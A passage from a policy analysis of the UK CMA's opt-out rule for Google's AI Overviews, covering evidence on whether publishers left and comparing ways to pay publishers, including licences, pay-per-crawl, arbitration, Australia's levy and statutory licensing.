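- **August 31, 2026:** Google opened the setting to all websites.
- **December 3, 2026:** The CMA's rule took legal force, apart from page-level control.
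- **March 3, 2027:** Google must offer page-level control.
- **October 10, 2030:** The rule ends with Google's designation, unless the CMA changes the date.

Google will report to the CMA on its compliance every six months in the first year and then annually. Publishers asked for an independent audit at the start, but the CMA decided that its powers to demand information and Google's implementation plan were enough.

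### Why the CMA stopped there

Several publishers wanted separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode. They argued that the two features work differently, and that a publisher might want to refuse AI Mode but feel obliged to stay in AI Overviews because of their prominence. Google said Search was an integrated product in which the two features increasingly work as one. The CMA accepted that separate controls could be effective, but thought they would burden Google more and might confuse publishers. It had seen no evidence that separate controls were necessary to achieve its aim.

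That reasoning is weaker for AI Mode than for smaller features. A publisher could reasonably want to refuse only AI Mode, which seems to send fewer readers to websites. The CMA is right that each added switch makes the system harder to understand, but two would be manageable.

The CMA also considered making Google use separate crawlers for Search and AI. Publishers such as the BBC and the Guardian's owner preferred this because they could then block the AI crawler themselves and see in their own records what it collected. The CMA judged the two remedies about equally effective. Even with separate crawlers, the CMA would still have to check that pages collected for Search did not reach Google's AI systems.

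Cost was the deciding factor in whether to require Google to separate its crawlers. Googlebot made about half of all crawls on the web in May 2025, according to figures the CMA cites, while Google's image crawler made 3.3 percent and its other crawlers 4.3 percent. Because these other crawlers are so much smaller, they give little indication of what it would cost Google to run a second one across the whole web. A second full-size crawler would also add a small cost for each of a very large number of sites. Microsoft, which competes with Google in search, told the CMA that separation would be disproportionate.

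Google's claims that opt-out controls would be difficult to build have become less persuasive. PPC Land reports that in February 2026 a senior Google executive described a clean opt-out as a huge engineering challenge. Google began testing one less than four months later.

### Choices for anyone designing an opt-out

Some publishers told the CMA that Google should have to ask before using their pages. The CMA kept the opt-out, saying that its rule dealt with Google's position in search and was separate from the government's work on copyright. The default matters because many owners will never open the relevant page in Search Console, so it will decide whether their pages appear in the answers, whatever they would have preferred.

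A compromise would be to require each owner to choose at their next login. The Act lets the CMA regulate how Google presents options and default settings, but the CMA has used this power only to require clear information. Ease of use also matters. Of the 14,638 sites in Liu's data that block Google-Extended, 9,198 do so through a Cloudflare feature that blocks a list of AI crawlers in one click.

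A right to opt out can be more useful to a publisher if it applies to individual pages and not only to the whole site. Suppose citations of a newspaper's routine articles earn it £900 a month, while AI answers based on its exclusive reports cost it £400 a month in lost visits. Excluding the whole site would lose the £900 and recover the £400, so the newspaper would not opt out. With page-level control, it could withhold only the exclusive reports and gain £400 a month.

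The control also has to work quickly, since an exclusive report may keep its value for only a few hours. A tag already on the page when Google first crawls it would probably be fast enough and need no extra crawling, but one the publisher adds later might be too slow.

A publisher that wants to refuse both training and AI answers in Search now has to use two separate controls, Google-Extended and a Search Console setting. Google-Extended itself covers both training and grounding in the Gemini app, which some publishers would like to control separately. Google defended combining them by warning of "free-riding", in which publishers accept grounding for the traffic but refuse the training that makes AI products possible. But publishers can already make that choice in Search by blocking Google-Extended and leaving the Search Console setting unchanged.

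A common standard could let a publisher state its choice once for every company that honours it, instead of managing several switches. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* that Google was adopting a training control under consideration at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. The CMA has said it will consider changing the page-level rule if an industry standard emerges.

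Enforcing a ban on retaliation requires a way to detect it. A drop in clicks proves little, because a longer AI Overview could also cause it, so the evidence has to come from positions in the ordinary results. Those positions change considerably even without retaliation. In Liu's data, sites that blocked Google-Extended had left the top ten for 26 percent of their keywords by the data provider's next capture, typically about three months later. Over the preceding interval, the figure was almost 25 percent.

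Suppose a publisher excludes half of its directories, chosen at random, and Google secretly raises the rate at which their pages drop out of the top ten from 25 to 30 percent. The publisher would need about 1,250 keywords in each half for a good chance of noticing, and more if the site's pages rise and fall together in the rankings. Few small publishers could run this test. The CMA could combine data from many of them, or use its legal powers to examine how Google's ranking systems use the setting.

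### Looking for sites that left

Only a site's owner can see whether it has opted out, so Liu looked for the expected effect. A site that opts out should keep its place in ordinary search while AI Overviews stop citing it. The consultancy Zyppy provided a check on this method by opting its own site out from September 1 to 29. It reported that its appearances in AI features fell by more than 99 percent within an hour and returned when it opted back in. In Liu's data, AI Overviews cited Zyppy on 6 of the 10 results pages where it ranked shortly before the trial and on none of the 7 where it ranked during the trial.

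Liu then compared 21,889 sites that block at least one AI crawler with 180,446 that block none. The blocking sites had already refused some AI uses, so they seemed the most likely to opt out. The main data are archived American results pages for 129,057 keywords, with two pages per keyword from before August 31 and one from after. AI Overviews had cited a site on 44 percent of the pages where the site ranked in the top ten.

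Few sites, if any, left immediately. A second data provider records each site's 50 most recent citations. Of the 14,871 blocking sites with a full record, at least 99.5 percent received a citation on or after September 6, a week after the setting became available. The share was the same among other sites.

Sites did not leave AI Overviews over the following weeks either. Among sites that blocked Google-Extended and ranked on only one page, 62 to 64 percent went uncited in the two periods before the change and 62 percent in the two periods after. Among those that ranked on 20 or more pages, the uncited share rose from 0.4 percent in August to 2.4 percent in September, then returned to 0.4 percent by November. Eight sites accounted for the rise, and AI Overviews later cited six of them again.

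These comparisons could miss a site that withdrew only one directory, so Liu also tracked the same sites on the same keywords over time, using the Wikipedia study's difference-in-differences method.

The citation rate fell 0.6 points for sites that block Google-Extended, from 45.0 to 44.4 percent, and 2.2 points for sites that block nothing, from 50.3 to 48.1 percent. Blocking sites therefore did slightly better, by 1.6 points. Liu's full estimate also compares sites on the same results page and adjusts for their rank, which reduces the difference to 1.10 points. If many blocking sites had left, the estimate would be negative.

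The table gives the main estimates in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate. In the first column, no domain counts for more than 50 results, so its figures describe typical sites. In the second, every result counts equally, so the largest sites dominate.

| Sites compared with those that block no AI crawler | Large sites capped | Every result equal |
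|---|---|---|
| Block Google-Extended | +1.10 (0.33) | −2.60 (0.91) |
| Same, without the 10 largest sites | +1.14 (0.33) | +0.56 (0.46) |
| Publishers and news sites that block Google-Extended | +1.00 (0.51) | +1.00 (0.43) |
| Same, only those that wrote the block by hand | +0.24 (0.66) | +0.74 (0.50) |
| Block only other AI crawlers | +0.55 (0.41) | −1.05 (0.49) |

The −2.60 comes from Amazon, PubMed Central and Reddit. AI Overviews continued to cite these sites, so the figure does not show that large sites opted out. It probably reflects the change in Google's choice of sources described earlier.

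The +1.10 estimate may also partly reflect an earlier trend, since blocking sites had already gained 0.60 points on the others between the two pages before August 31. If that trend had continued by itself, the estimate would shrink to +0.30, with a range from −0.86 to +1.46. At the bottom of that range, about 2 percent of blocking sites could have left (0.86 ÷ 42.6), assuming that none of the others did. The study therefore rules out a large early exit but not a small one.

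Liu also tracked 423 large blocking sites individually. By November, AI Overviews had stopped citing only one of them, Reuters, which ranked on 108 pages without being cited and kept its snippets on all of them. This is consistent with Reuters using the new setting, but Reuters has not said whether it did. Penske Media and Chegg, which had sued Google over AI Overviews, were still cited about as often as before.

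Eleven weeks may be too short to judge. To see how quickly sites adopt such controls, Liu looked at large sites that now block Google-Extended and found that only 22 to 29 percent had done so within 60 days of its launch. If a tenth of blocking sites eventually opt out, and do so at that pace, 2 to 3 percent would have left after 60 days, which is close to the limit of what the study could detect. If they moved as quickly as sites that blocked OpenAI's training crawler, about 5 percent would have left, and Liu would probably have detected it.

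Blocking AI crawlers also doesn't reliably show that a publisher wants to leave AI Overviews, because a site may get nothing from having its content used for training but gets some visits from being cited. Liu cites a study by Lin in which news sites fell in traffic rankings after blocking OpenAI's search crawler, but not after blocking its training crawler.

### Why sites stayed

Liu concludes that the search penalty was not the reason these sites stayed in AI Overviews, and the evidence supports that for most of them over this short period. They may still have been unhappy with the arrangement, because a publisher can object to AI Overviews and yet lose if it alone leaves, as in the earlier bargaining example. Google warns on its help page that content from other sites "may appear similar to yours".

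Publishers also lacked the click data they needed to decide whether to opt out. Southern (2026), in *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out*, reported in June that Google did not yet supply it. On December 2, Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Consolidated Its AI Documentation*, described click data in Search Console as new. Liu's last results pages date from November 19, so many owners probably made their first decision without knowing how many clicks their citations brought. Repeating Liu's study in mid-2027 would be a fairer test.

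The earlier tie may also have harmed publishers that never wanted to leave, by weakening their position in any talks about payment. The right to leave may now help some of them negotiate, but there is no evidence yet that it has, and Liu's data do not include payments.

### Cohen and Davies against the CMA

Cohen and Davies predicted, before the CMA's final decision, that publishers would gain little from opting out. Davies makes the argument in Wolters Kluwer's *AI Overviews Are Harming Competition, Letting Publishers Opt-out Won't Help*. In their view, the main harm is that Google keeps traffic on its own page by placing its answer above the websites it draws on. If one publisher opts out, the answer stays there, and that publisher is at a disadvantage to competitors that stay in and keep their citations.

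They add that an opt-out could itself cause harm. Answers could get worse, or become politically slanted, if some kinds of publisher opted out more often than others. If a publisher opted out but a partner had republished its article, Google might cite the partner instead. Small publishers could lose income, and if the remedy didn't require payment, it could appear to approve Google's free use of work from publishers that hadn't opted out.

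Studies that Liu cites found that reputable news sites block AI crawlers several times as often as sites that spread misinformation. If the reputable sites also opted out of AI Overviews in large numbers, the remaining sources could be poorer, but this has not happened so far. The republishing problem is more immediate because it could already affect the few sites that opt out. The CMA's rule forbids Google to get around an opt-out deliberately, but it probably would not cover a copy that Googlebot finds on a partner's site through ordinary crawling.

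The CMA instead wants publishers to make an informed choice, and a publisher that understands the opt-out setting and decides to remain has made one. The CMA also believes that a usable right to refuse will improve publishers' bargaining position and give Google a reason to treat them better. The rule could therefore achieve the CMA's aims even if no publisher opted out. Under Cohen and Davies's standard, it would succeed only if so many sites opted out that Google could no longer write good answers, and thousands might not be enough.

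Cohen and Davies have so far been right about whether publishers would use the opt-out. Their argument about traffic is also strong, because the controls don't change where Google puts its answer or how many people stop reading there. But the CMA has the better case for keeping the right. Without it, publishers would again be unable to refuse a bad offer under any payment scheme, and the right's cost to Google now looks modest. The CMA's claim that the right will shift bargaining power is still a forecast.

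### Measuring success without exits

The CMA plans to monitor how publishers use the controls and what happens in the market, including traffic and deals with Google. Counting opt-outs alone would be misleading, because some publishers may opt out after misunderstanding the setting and others may stay in because Google has offered them money.

New deals are the most useful sign that the opt-out right is working, if they go to publishers with distinctive content. The CMA could ask Google for its correspondence with publishers and check whether Google now makes offers more often when publishers ask for payment. This would show a change well before total payments rise.

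How publishers use the page-level control after March 2027 will help explain why so few sites have opted out. If publishers start to withhold their exclusive articles and leave the rest available, the control they had in 2026 was too coarse. If they withhold nothing, even with click data and page-level control, the likelier explanation is that no single publisher gains by opting out. More controls would not solve that problem, and there would be a stronger case for payment or for changes to the results page.

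## Setting payment for content

The opt-out lets publishers turn down a bad offer, but it does not oblige Google to make a better one. A payment scheme has to specify who sets the price, what the payment depends on, and what happens when the two sides disagree. Publishers can negotiate private licences, charge AI companies for each crawl or each use, or bargain as a group. Governments can send disputes to arbitration, give publishers a legal right to payment, or let a court or regulator fix the rate. Several of these methods were tried in the decade before AI Overviews appeared, when publishers and platforms fought over news links and snippets.

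### Private licences

A private licence is a contract that names the content, the permitted uses, the term and the fee. Google already has thousands of these licences. Erickson says in *Google’s ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*, a company post from June 2026, that Google pays more than 5,500 European publications to show extracts of their articles in Search, including in its AI features. Google also pays more than 2,800 partners in 33 countries through its News Showcase programme. The post gives no amounts, and it is unclear whether Google raised the fees when it extended the licences to AI features.

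A third programme, the News AI pilot, pays for wider rights and for experiments with AI features. Google's *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships* named Der Spiegel, El País, The Guardian and The Washington Post among the first members in December 2025. Tobitt (2026) reported in *Google promises 'more focused deals' with news publishers* that the Financial Times joined in February. By June the pilot included more than 200 publications.

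The fees may depend on publishers giving Google broad rights over their content, including for AI training. PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Google asked publishers in this pilot for such rights and that those who refused would lose the fees. The report relies on one unnamed source. If it is right, a single fee covers several uses, and nobody can tell the price of each. The condition resembles the one publishers objected to in Search, but here publishers who refuse lose a fee rather than readers.

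Private licences mostly go to well-known publishers and Reddit, and small forums and local newspapers rarely get an offer.

### What Google pays for a contribution

In October 2024 a Google spokesperson said the company would not share advertising revenue with publishers cited in AI Overviews (Fortune, 2024). But in September 2026, The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* reported that Google was paying roughly 100 digital publishers based on how much their content contributes to its AI answers.

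*Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) describes how this "AI contribution pilot" works. Google approaches a publisher, which joins through Search Console. Google decides when the publisher's content has contributed significantly to an answer in AI Overviews, AI Mode or the Gemini app. The publisher sees a monthly sum with no explanation of how Google calculated it, and can leave at any time. The pilot extends well beyond news and has appealed more to small and mid-sized publishers than to large ones.

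Google counts web content toward payment only when it shapes the answer, according to a help page quoted in *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue* (Schwartz, 2026). A cited page earns nothing if Google's system writes the answer first and then uses the page to confirm a fact or supply a link.

Payments varied widely, according to The Information's sources. One early member earns more than $1 million a year, another publisher had earned $50,000 to $60,000 in a few months, and smaller sites had received less than $1,000 over several months. Schwartz's headline gives 0.1 percent of advertising revenue as the rate for all 100 publishers, but according to the passage it relies on, several small and mid-sized sites receive less than that.

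Even so, the payment is far smaller than the likely loss. Suppose a site earns $500,000 a year from advertising, half of it from Google visits, and AI Overviews remove 16 percent of those visits. The site would lose $40,000 a year, while a payment of 0.1 percent of its advertising revenue would be $500.

Low payments are only weak evidence that Google can easily replace most small sites, because Google sets the amounts alone and the sites cannot check them. A price negotiated between two equally informed sides would be better evidence of what the content is worth.

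### Charging for each crawl or each answer

A publisher can also set a price and let AI companies decide whether to pay it. In a pay-per-crawl scheme, the publisher blocks AI crawlers, usually through an intermediary that can recognise them. If an AI company agrees to the price, its crawler gets the page and the intermediary passes the payment to the publisher. Brookings counts more than a dozen such intermediaries, up from a handful in 2024. They include the startups TollBit and ScalePost as well as Cloudflare, which began blocking AI crawlers by default in mid-2025. Some charge per crawl, and others share revenue according to which sources an answer used.

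The payment depends heavily on the unit of charge and on whether the AI company stores the page. Suppose an AI company uses the newspaper's passport guide in 2,000 answers a week.

| Basis of payment | What the AI company does | Weekly payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent per crawl | Fetches the page for every answer | $20.00 |
| 1 cent per crawl | Fetches the page once and stores it | $0.01 |
| 0.1 cent per answer | Either | $2.00 |

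Pay-per-crawl charges an AI company each time it fetches a page, so the company can cut its bill by storing pages and reusing them. Payment per answer removes that loophole, but only the AI company knows how many answers used a page. The publisher therefore needs a right to inspect the company's records.

Pay-per-crawl has a larger limitation because it does not work with Google Search. Googlebot collects pages for both ordinary results and AI answers, so a publisher that demanded payment from it would risk being dropped from Search. The new Search Console control lets a publisher keep its pages out of AI answers but not charge for their use.

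Brookings also warns that publishers could become more dependent on the companies whose products reduce their traffic. Google and Microsoft run both AI products and the systems that pay publishers, and large technology companies could buy the independent startups. The danger is clearest in Google's contribution pilot, where the company controls a site's search visits, its AI income and the only measure of what its content contributed. An outside auditor and fixed-term contracts would reduce that dependence, but refusing the money would not, because the publisher would still rely on Google for visits.

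### A legal right to payment

A publisher whose readers come mainly through one platform may get little from either private licences or posted prices. Several European countries responded by giving press publishers a legal right over extracts of their articles. Germany did so in 2013 but let publishers waive the fee. Google stopped showing extracts from publishers that did not waive it, and visits to their sites fell. Spain went further in 2014 and barred publishers from waiving payment. Google closed Google News there until 2022, and news sites lost visits. Calzada and Gil studied both episodes, and Athey, Mobius and Pal studied the Spanish closure. ICLE cites their papers as evidence against the claim that news aggregators live off publishers' work.

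These results show that a right to payment may produce no money if the platform is free to withdraw. They are a poor guide to AI Overviews, which reduce visits to publishers' sites, whereas links and short extracts had increased them.

In 2019 the European Union gave press publishers in all member states a similar right. In 2020 the French competition authority ordered Google to negotiate with publishers because it suspected that Google had imposed unfair conditions and frustrated the purpose of the law (The News Nigeria, 2020). ICLE notes that the Paris Court of Appeal supported this approach but held that the right guaranteed a genuine negotiation rather than payment.

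The authority applied the same idea to Meta on July 8, 2026. According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Related rights*, two press organisations had each negotiated an agreement with Meta for their members, one covering use until the end of 2024 and the other until January 31, 2025. Talks on new agreements failed, and the members have received nothing since, although their articles still circulate on Meta's services.

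The authority objected to how Meta had bargained. Meta insisted on its own method of calculating the fee, refused to discuss most of its services, and withheld the information publishers needed to judge its offers. The authority found that this was likely to be an abuse of a dominant position. Its interim order has four parts:

- Meta has to negotiate in good faith on objective criteria, covering use since the start of 2025.
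- It has 15 days to hand over the information that the publishers need.
- It may not change how it displays the members' content during the talks.
- It has to report regularly on its compliance.

The ban on changing the display improves on the German and Spanish laws because Meta can't threaten publishers with a worse listing while they bargain. But the order sets no price, and the two sides could negotiate in good faith and still fail to agree. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, Meta appealed on August 6 and the Paris Court of Appeal held a hearing on September 17.

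French publishers want the authority to treat AI Overviews the same way. *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a trade association asked the authority in August to make Google return to negotiations and develop a payment scheme. The article describes the Meta ruling as requiring a payment plan, but according to the authority's own statement, the ruling requires only talks and information.

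Google could also argue that the right does not cover AI answers. ICLE points out that the EU right excludes links, single words and very short extracts, and that an AI answer may reproduce no more than that. The EU's highest court recently upheld Italy's payment rules but held that they apply only when a platform uses press articles in a way the law covers. In *Like Company v. Google Ireland*, a Hungarian court has asked the same court whether Gemini's training and answers infringe publishers' rights. If the court rules that answers written in new words do not infringe those rights, national payment schemes that rely on the press right will not cover most AI Overviews.

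### How arbitration brings two offers together

When talks fail, an arbitrator can set the price. An arbitrator who tends to split the difference gives both sides a reason to exaggerate. If the platform offers 0 and the publisher asks for 20, the payment is 10, but asking for 40 would raise the payment to 20.

Final-offer arbitration removes this reward. Each side submits one figure, and the arbitrator must choose one of the two unchanged. Suppose the arbitrator picks whichever is closer to their own idea of a fair payment. Neither side knows what the arbitrator considers fair, but both know it is equally likely to be any figure from 5 to 10. The middle of that range is 7.5, the payment that the earlier bargaining example produced.

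If the platform offers 5, the publisher's choices look like this:

| Publisher asks for | Halfway point between the offers | Chance the publisher wins | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.5 | 70% | 7.1 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 50% | 7.5 |
| 12 | 8.5 | 30% | 7.1 |
| 14 | 9.5 | 10% | 5.9 |
| 20 | 12.5 | 0% | 5.0 |

The publisher wins when the arbitrator's figure is above the midpoint between the two offers. If the publisher asks for 12, it wins 30 percent of the time and otherwise receives 5, so the average payment is 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 5 = 7.1. Raising its offer above 10 reduces the average payment because the lower chance of winning outweighs the higher price.

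The platform faces the same problem. If the publisher asks for 10, a platform that offers 0 always loses and pays 10, because the arbitrator's figure is never below 5, the midpoint between the two offers. If it offers 5, it pays 7.5 on average. The platform therefore moves from 0 to 5, and the publisher from 20 to 10. Since both expect 7.5 on average, they can also agree on that amount beforehand and save the cost of arbitration.

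The better the two sides can predict what the arbitrator will consider fair, the closer together their offers will be. If the fair figure could be anything from 7 to 8, they would offer 7 and 8, but if it could be anything from 0 to 20, they would still offer 0 and 20 and the procedure would achieve nothing. Estimates of the share of search revenue that depends on news differ about seventyfold, so an arbitrator in a dispute over AI answers might be very hard to predict. Records of how often answers use a publisher's pages, and of the revenue from those answers, would narrow the range of plausible figures. The order for information in the French Meta case could therefore matter as much as the duty to negotiate.

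### Australia, Canada and the threat to withdraw

Australia put final-offer arbitration into its News Media Bargaining Code in 2021. The Hindu reported that parliament passed the law after Google and Facebook had signed deals with news organisations to avoid its mandatory rules. The payments therefore came from private deals, and no arbitrator reviewed their terms.

Platforms could escape their obligations under the code by removing news. Canada's Online News Act, which took effect in 2023, soon ran into the same problem. The Daily Aus' *Tech giants face new News Bargaining Incentive levy* reports that Meta responded by blocking access to news. Google instead agreed in November 2023 to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year and kept news in its results. These outcomes fit the bargaining model, in which a platform that loses little by dropping news will drop it before paying a high price.

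Australia responded with a charge that a platform can't avoid by removing news. Parliament passed the News Bargaining Incentive on August 20, 2026, and the country's tax office, the ATO, lists it as in force from August 27. Johnson Winter Slattery (2026), a law firm, sets out the details:

- The charge is 2.75 percent of a company group's Australian digital advertising revenue.
- It applies to groups with more than 250 million Australian dollars of such revenue that run a large search or social media service.
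- A group can reduce the charge by paying news businesses. Each dollar paid to a large one takes $1.50 off the charge, and each dollar paid to a small or medium one takes off $2.
- The reduction counts only if the group has deals with at least eight news businesses.

A platform with 4 billion Australian dollars of advertising revenue would owe a charge of 110 million. If no other limits applied, it could cancel the whole charge by paying about 73 million to large publishers or 55 million to smaller ones. The Australian Government says a deal counts in a financial reporting period only if the platform completes it before that period ends.

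A single deal can offset at most 25 percent of the charge, and this limit also affects who gets the money. In the example, a platform could pay three large publishers about 18.3 million each and five small ones 13.75 million between them, so the three would receive 80 percent of the money. UTS (2026), a newsletter from the University of Technology Sydney, likewise concluded before the vote that two or three large news companies could each still take the full 25 percent. News Corp and Nine, two of the largest, doubted the government's forecast that the pool would stay at 200 to 250 million a year.

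If a platform pays the charge instead, the government passes the money to news businesses under a formula that UTS calls an international precedent. Ten percent goes to the Australian Associated Press, the national news agency, and to grants for organisations with revenue under 150,000 dollars. The government divides the other 90 percent according to how many staff and eligible freelancers each business has who mainly report, check or edit core news. Presenters and opinion writers do not count. Each worker at a regional outlet, a business with revenue under 50 million dollars, or an outlet for diverse communities counts as 1.2 workers.

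Suppose the fund holds 100 million dollars and all applicants together have a weighted total of 6,000 workers. A regional paper with ten reporters counts as 12 weighted workers, so it receives 90 million × 12 ÷ 6,000 = 180,000 dollars a year. It must also maintain its staff numbers the following year.

This formula pays for reporting regardless of how many people search for it, so it could help local papers whose council reports are hard to replace but worth little to Google. However, it does not price the content itself, so a paper whose work Google uses constantly gets no more than a rival with the same number of reporters whose work Google never uses.

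The law covers search engines that use language models to summarise results but excludes services that rely solely or mainly on those models. It therefore applies to Google Search, including AI Overviews, but probably not to chatbots. If readers and advertising move to chatbots, the scheme will raise less money unless Australia extends it to cover them.

### Rates set by a regulator

A court or regulator can also set the payment. ICLE reports that Belgium, the Czech Republic, Greece and Italy give a regulator or ministry a role in determining fair compensation when a platform and a press publisher cannot agree. A French bill described by the European Audiovisual Observatory would let either side refer a dispute to Arcom, the media regulator, which could accept one side's proposal or determine the amount independently.

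That freedom gives both sides less reason to make reasonable offers. In the example above, a publisher that asked for 20 would lose to a platform that offered 5. But Arcom could reject both figures and choose 7.5, so the publisher would lose little by asking for too much. In return, Arcom does not have to approve an extreme offer when both sides have misjudged, which may be a sensible trade while nobody knows the right price for an AI answer.

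Under a statutory licence, the law permits every AI company to use the covered works, a regulator sets the royalty, and a collecting body usually divides the money among the owners. Brookings cites a European Parliament study that recommends this approach as the main framework. Music is a precedent for large-scale collective licensing.

A compulsory licence takes away the publisher's right to refuse, a remedy the CMA has just created. Brookings therefore prefers a version that lets publishers leave and negotiate their own deals. That version would probably suit most small publishers, which would receive a royalty without negotiating. But if the most distinctive publishers left for better deals, the regulator would be pricing the content that is easiest to replace, and the royalty could be low.

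### Which publishers each method reaches

| Method | Who sets the price | Publishers it mainly reaches | Publishers it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private licence | Publisher and platform | Well-known news brands, Reddit | Local papers, independent forums |
| Google's contribution pilot | Google | About 100 invited sites, not only news | Almost everyone else |
| Pay-per-crawl | Publisher, or a marketplace | Any site that can block crawlers | All sites, for use in Google Search |
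| Collective bargaining | A publishers' group and the platform | Members of the group | Outsiders, including most forums |
| Code with final-offer arbitration | An arbitrator, if talks fail | Registered news businesses | Forums, reference and hobby sites |
| Press publishers' right | Publisher and platform, under supervision | Press publishers and news agencies | Forums, reference and hobby sites |
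| Australian charge and fund | Parliament | News businesses, with grants for tiny ones | Forums, reference and hobby sites |
| Statutory licence | A regulator | In principle, all owners of works used | Sites whose value lies in facts nobody owns |

Most of the payment schemes that governments have tried cover only news, because legislators wanted to support journalism, not to price every web page. An AI Overview about tax rules or bicycle repair draws on many other kinds of site, and those sites lose visits too. Wikipedia would gain little even from a statutory licence, since it already permits reuse of its text.

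Payment schemes also differ in which platforms they bind. ICLE objects to securing payment through competition law because a new AI company without market power could take as many readers from publishers as Google does and owe them nothing. Google could also avoid paying by offering the same summaries in a separate service that does not dominate its market. Copyright would apply to all these companies alike, so ICLE thinks it should determine who owes what. This is a good argument against relying on competition law alone, but a weaker one for leaving Google's terms as they are, because a publisher can withhold its pages from a small AI company without losing most of its readers.

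### Whether payment makes search worse

The Spanish closure gives some support to the objection that compulsory payment is a tax on linking. If every link or extract costs money, a platform has a reason to show fewer of them. But whether the objection holds depends on what triggers the fee. Australia's charge depends on advertising revenue, so adding a link costs the platform nothing. A fee for grounding would also leave ordinary links free, although Google might then use fewer sources in its answers.

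A fee for each use could weaken AI answers by pushing Google towards free sources. If two sites give the correct passport fee and only one charges Google, Google will use the free one, and only the site that charges loses. On a medical question, however, the site that charges may be more reliable, and the fee would push Google towards a worse source. A fixed annual fee avoids this because each additional use costs nothing, but it doesn't pay more to the publishers whose pages contribute most. No experiment has yet measured how much either kind of fee changes the quality of AI answers.

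Payment could also speed up the loss of readers. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) analyses a marketplace, such as a stock-photo site, where two creators sell work of different quality. The site also sells images from an AI model that it trains on their work. It sets one price for the creators' work and another for the AI images, and a creator leaves if her income does not cover her costs.

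In the version without payment for training, the weaker creator earns money only from sales. The site needs her work to train its model, so it keeps the price of creators' work low enough for her to go on selling. In the other version, creators can opt out of training, and those who take part get a share of the AI revenue. The weaker creator can cover her costs from that share, so the site raises the price of creators' work. Her customers switch to AI images, and she sells nothing. The quality and price of the AI images are the same in both versions.

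When the site pays the two creators, both earn more. The total gain across all parties also rises because more buyers get images that match their taste. Buyers are still worse off because they pay higher prices, and the site earns less if it would not have paid voluntarily.

Google does not set the price of a newspaper article, but it does decide how much of the results page its own answer fills, so a similar mechanism could operate in search. Suppose a publisher needs 50 a month to survive. It earns 50 from visits when the AI answer is short and 20 when it is long, and the long answer brings the platform an extra 25. The platform would lose more than 25 if the publisher closed. Without a payment law, the platform keeps the answer short, because covering the publisher's shortfall of 30 would cost more than the extra 25. If the law requires a payment of 35 whichever answer the platform shows,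 it can switch to the long answer without losing the publisher. The publisher then earns 55 instead of 50 but has far fewer readers.

This result holds only if the platform needs that particular publisher. Google has little reason to protect visits to a site it can easily replace, whether or not it pays that site. The payment also has to be large enough to keep the publisher in business. Luo and colleagues found that when creators are paid according to how much their work improves the AI, a displaced creator whose work adds little may leave despite the payment. The small sites in Google's pilot, which received less than $1,000 over several months, look more like that case.

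Creators in the model are better off with payment, so the model is a reason to design payments carefully, not to avoid them. A fee that rose as a publisher's visits fell would make it more expensive for a platform to replace those visits with its own answer, while a fixed fee would not. This also matters to publishers that sell subscriptions, because a fee doesn't replace the future subscribers that visits can bring in.

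### The CMA's next step

Britain has so far left the price to negotiation. CMA chief executive Sarah Cardell wrote to the chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on July 13, 2026 that the CMA is ready to bring forward further measures, including work on payment for content, if the opt-out rule does not secure "a fair exchange of value".

The letter does not define a fair exchange. Total payments could rise because Google paid a few large publishers more, while most sites still received nothing. The CMA would need to decide whether that counts as success before judging whether the opt-out had been enough.

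The 2024 Act lets the CMA use a form of final-offer arbitration as a last resort. The CMA would first have to impose a rule requiring fair payment terms and find that Google had broken it. If its other powers could not fix the problem within a reasonable time, it could ask Google and the publisher for one offer each and choose one of the two offers. The CMA would then need evidence of what the publisher's pages add to Google's answers. Google's pilot already calculates a monthly figure for each member's contribution, so the CMA could start by asking Google for its method.

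## Regulating the layout and links of the results page

Payment can replace lost income, but it does not bring readers back. Publishers that need visitors to subscribe, donate or contribute also need people to see and use their links. The CMA has set two requirements that affect this. The publisher requirement, in force since December 3, 2026, covers credit for sources and data on how people use them. The fair-ranking requirement, which Google must meet by December 17, covers the order of items on the page. Neither limits the length of an AI Overview.

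### Credit for sources

The CMA's *Publisher CR Notice* (CR stands for conduct requirement) requires Google to take reasonable steps to credit publishers clearly and accurately in its AI features, and to give users a clear way to reach the source. Google may also consider users' experience, "design aesthetics" and the diversity of sources, which gives it a lot of discretion. On a phone, for example, an AI Overview may show no sources until the user presses "Show more". The notice does not specify whether that is clear enough.

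The draft rule required "sufficient" attribution, but many respondents wanted "prominent" attribution or a minimum standard. Google argued that no attribution rule was needed, and that the draft rule could worsen the page and even reduce clicks. It also objected to draft guidance about crediting sources that made a "significant contribution" to an answer, saying it might have to list dozens of irrelevant or unreliable pages. The CMA dropped that phrase. It also declined to prescribe a design because it thought doing so could harm users and hinder innovation.

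The CMA may judge the results by counting links or by asking whether users trust the answers. Counting links would be a mistake, since AI Overviews already cite a median of eight sources and people rarely open them. The share of users who open a cited source is a better measure, and Google has to calculate it for publishers anyway.

Google must also explain how it chooses which sources to credit, how it checks that the credit is accurate, and how publishers can report errors. It does not have to publish its error rate, because the CMA feared that disclosure by Google alone would put it at a disadvantage and had no evidence that Google was less accurate than its competitors. The CMA also rejected a dedicated complaints process, because Google might have to handle complaints from a large part of an index of several billion websites. A publisher whose page Google misrepresents can report the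 error or withdraw the page, but withdrawing it also means losing the citation.

### What the engagement data will show

The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* list the data that Google should give each publisher:

- how often its content appears in AI features
- how often people click through to its site from them
- the click-through rate, which is clicks divided by appearances
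- a way to identify visits from AI features in the publisher's own records

The last item lets a publisher test Google's claim that clicks from AI features are of higher quality. A newspaper can compare subscription rates for visitors from AI features and visitors from ordinary results. The CMA preferred this to a quality score from Google because publishers would trust their own measurements more.

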